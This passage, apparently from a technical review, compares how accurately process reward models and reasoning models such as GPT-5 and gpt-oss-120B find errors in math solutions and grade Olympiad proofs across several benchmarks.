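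A verifier that guesses whether a solution has an error and then picks a step at random would have a first-error F1 of about 10 on solutions of about nine steps. By that standard, Qwen's PRMs are well above chance and Skywork's is slightly below it. Pandit and colleagues say that the best PRMs do much worse than random guessing at finding first errors, but they put random guessing at 50, which is too high because a guesser also has to name the right step.

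General reasoning models did much better. The table gives the same kind of F1 on Hard2Verify for judging every step, judging whole solutions, and finding the first error.

| Verifier | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

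These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors probably score higher. The first-error figures also understate what these models could do. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on each step and took the first rejected step as the answer, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, though weaker models often scored lower with this method.

The step-level score of gpt-oss-120B also rose with more reasoning, from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B did not help. PRMs that output only a score cannot reason longer about a difficult step, which may be one reason they have fallen behind on hard proofs.

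### Grading whole proofs

Newer work has moved towards whole proofs and stronger verifiers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading closed models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open ones. The models judged proofs that language models had written for Olympiad-level problems and that experts had graded. On the two sets graded out of 7, only a proof with full marks counted as correct.

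The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low reasoning setting. Each model judged every proof three times with the same prompt, and the smaller models were up to 25% less likely to give the same verdict all three times.

The smaller models lost accuracy mainly by accepting flawed proofs, which they did at a rate 13.3 points higher on average than the closed models. Their rate of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In one case, gpt-oss-120B repeated an invalid step with inequalities and approved it. In another, it invented the justification that the proof lacked and then passed the proof. Filling gaps this way would make omissions especially hard to catch, because the verifier may not detect that the solver left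 them.

Stricter instructions can make a verifier less accurate. One of the three prompts asked for strict step-by-step grading, and it reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model judging each step separately may miss parts of the proof that resolve an apparent problem. The verifier in *LeanPRM* similarly tended to flag errors earlier than the experts did.

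To find out whether the smaller models lacked the mathematical ability, Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent search for better prompts, using 140 flawed proofs in which GPT-5 Mini had marked the error. gpt-oss-120B found the marked error in 137 of them with at least one of 12 prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone. Because the model tends to fill gaps, one prompt told it to repair the proof, then reject the proof if the repair was substantial.

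The evidence is limited because people checked only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's 140 annotations and because 12 attempts give a model many chances to find an error. Some of these prompts, when used alone, also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

The final method therefore combines 12 judgements and accepts a proof if at least eight are favourable. Five use the same general prompt and the other seven use specialised ones, such as one that checks how the proof uses theorems. On ProofBench, one of the three test sets, the method raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs it judged consistently from 76.8% to 92.0%. Repeated votes had not helped gpt-oss-20B on Hard2Verify, so the variety of prompts may matter more than the number of judgements.

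These figures are much better than first-error scores partly because the task is easier. A verifier gets full credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if the step it objects to is correct. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 89.7% on whole solutions and 70.6% when it had to identify the first wrong step.

### Choosing a test

Zheng and colleagues' 2025 survey of PRMs describes PRMBench and ProcessBench as complementary, and the two do suit different jobs. PRMBench has about 757 cases for each class of error, while the natural part of the FG-PRM test has only 50 solutions for each kind. A developer who wants to know whether a change to a verifier helps it catch more missing premises would need a sample as large as PRMBench's, and experts would take a long time to collect one from natural errors. The result is best used to compare versions of one verifier, because a wrong label affects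 both versions equally.

Tests for deciding whether a verifier is good enough to use, and which threshold to set, should use solutions from the model it will judge, because natural errors also differ between models. All three closed verifiers that Pandit and colleagues compared caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily and Gemini 2.5 Pro's least easily, on the same kind of problem.

Neither kind of test is a good measure of how well a PRM chooses among finished answers. *PRMBench* reports an experiment in which seven PRMs each picked one of eight solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview to problems from MATH and OlympiadBench. Their average accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1% and had almost no relation to their PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd's PRM, which scored lowest of the seven on PRMBench, chose slightly better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored highest.
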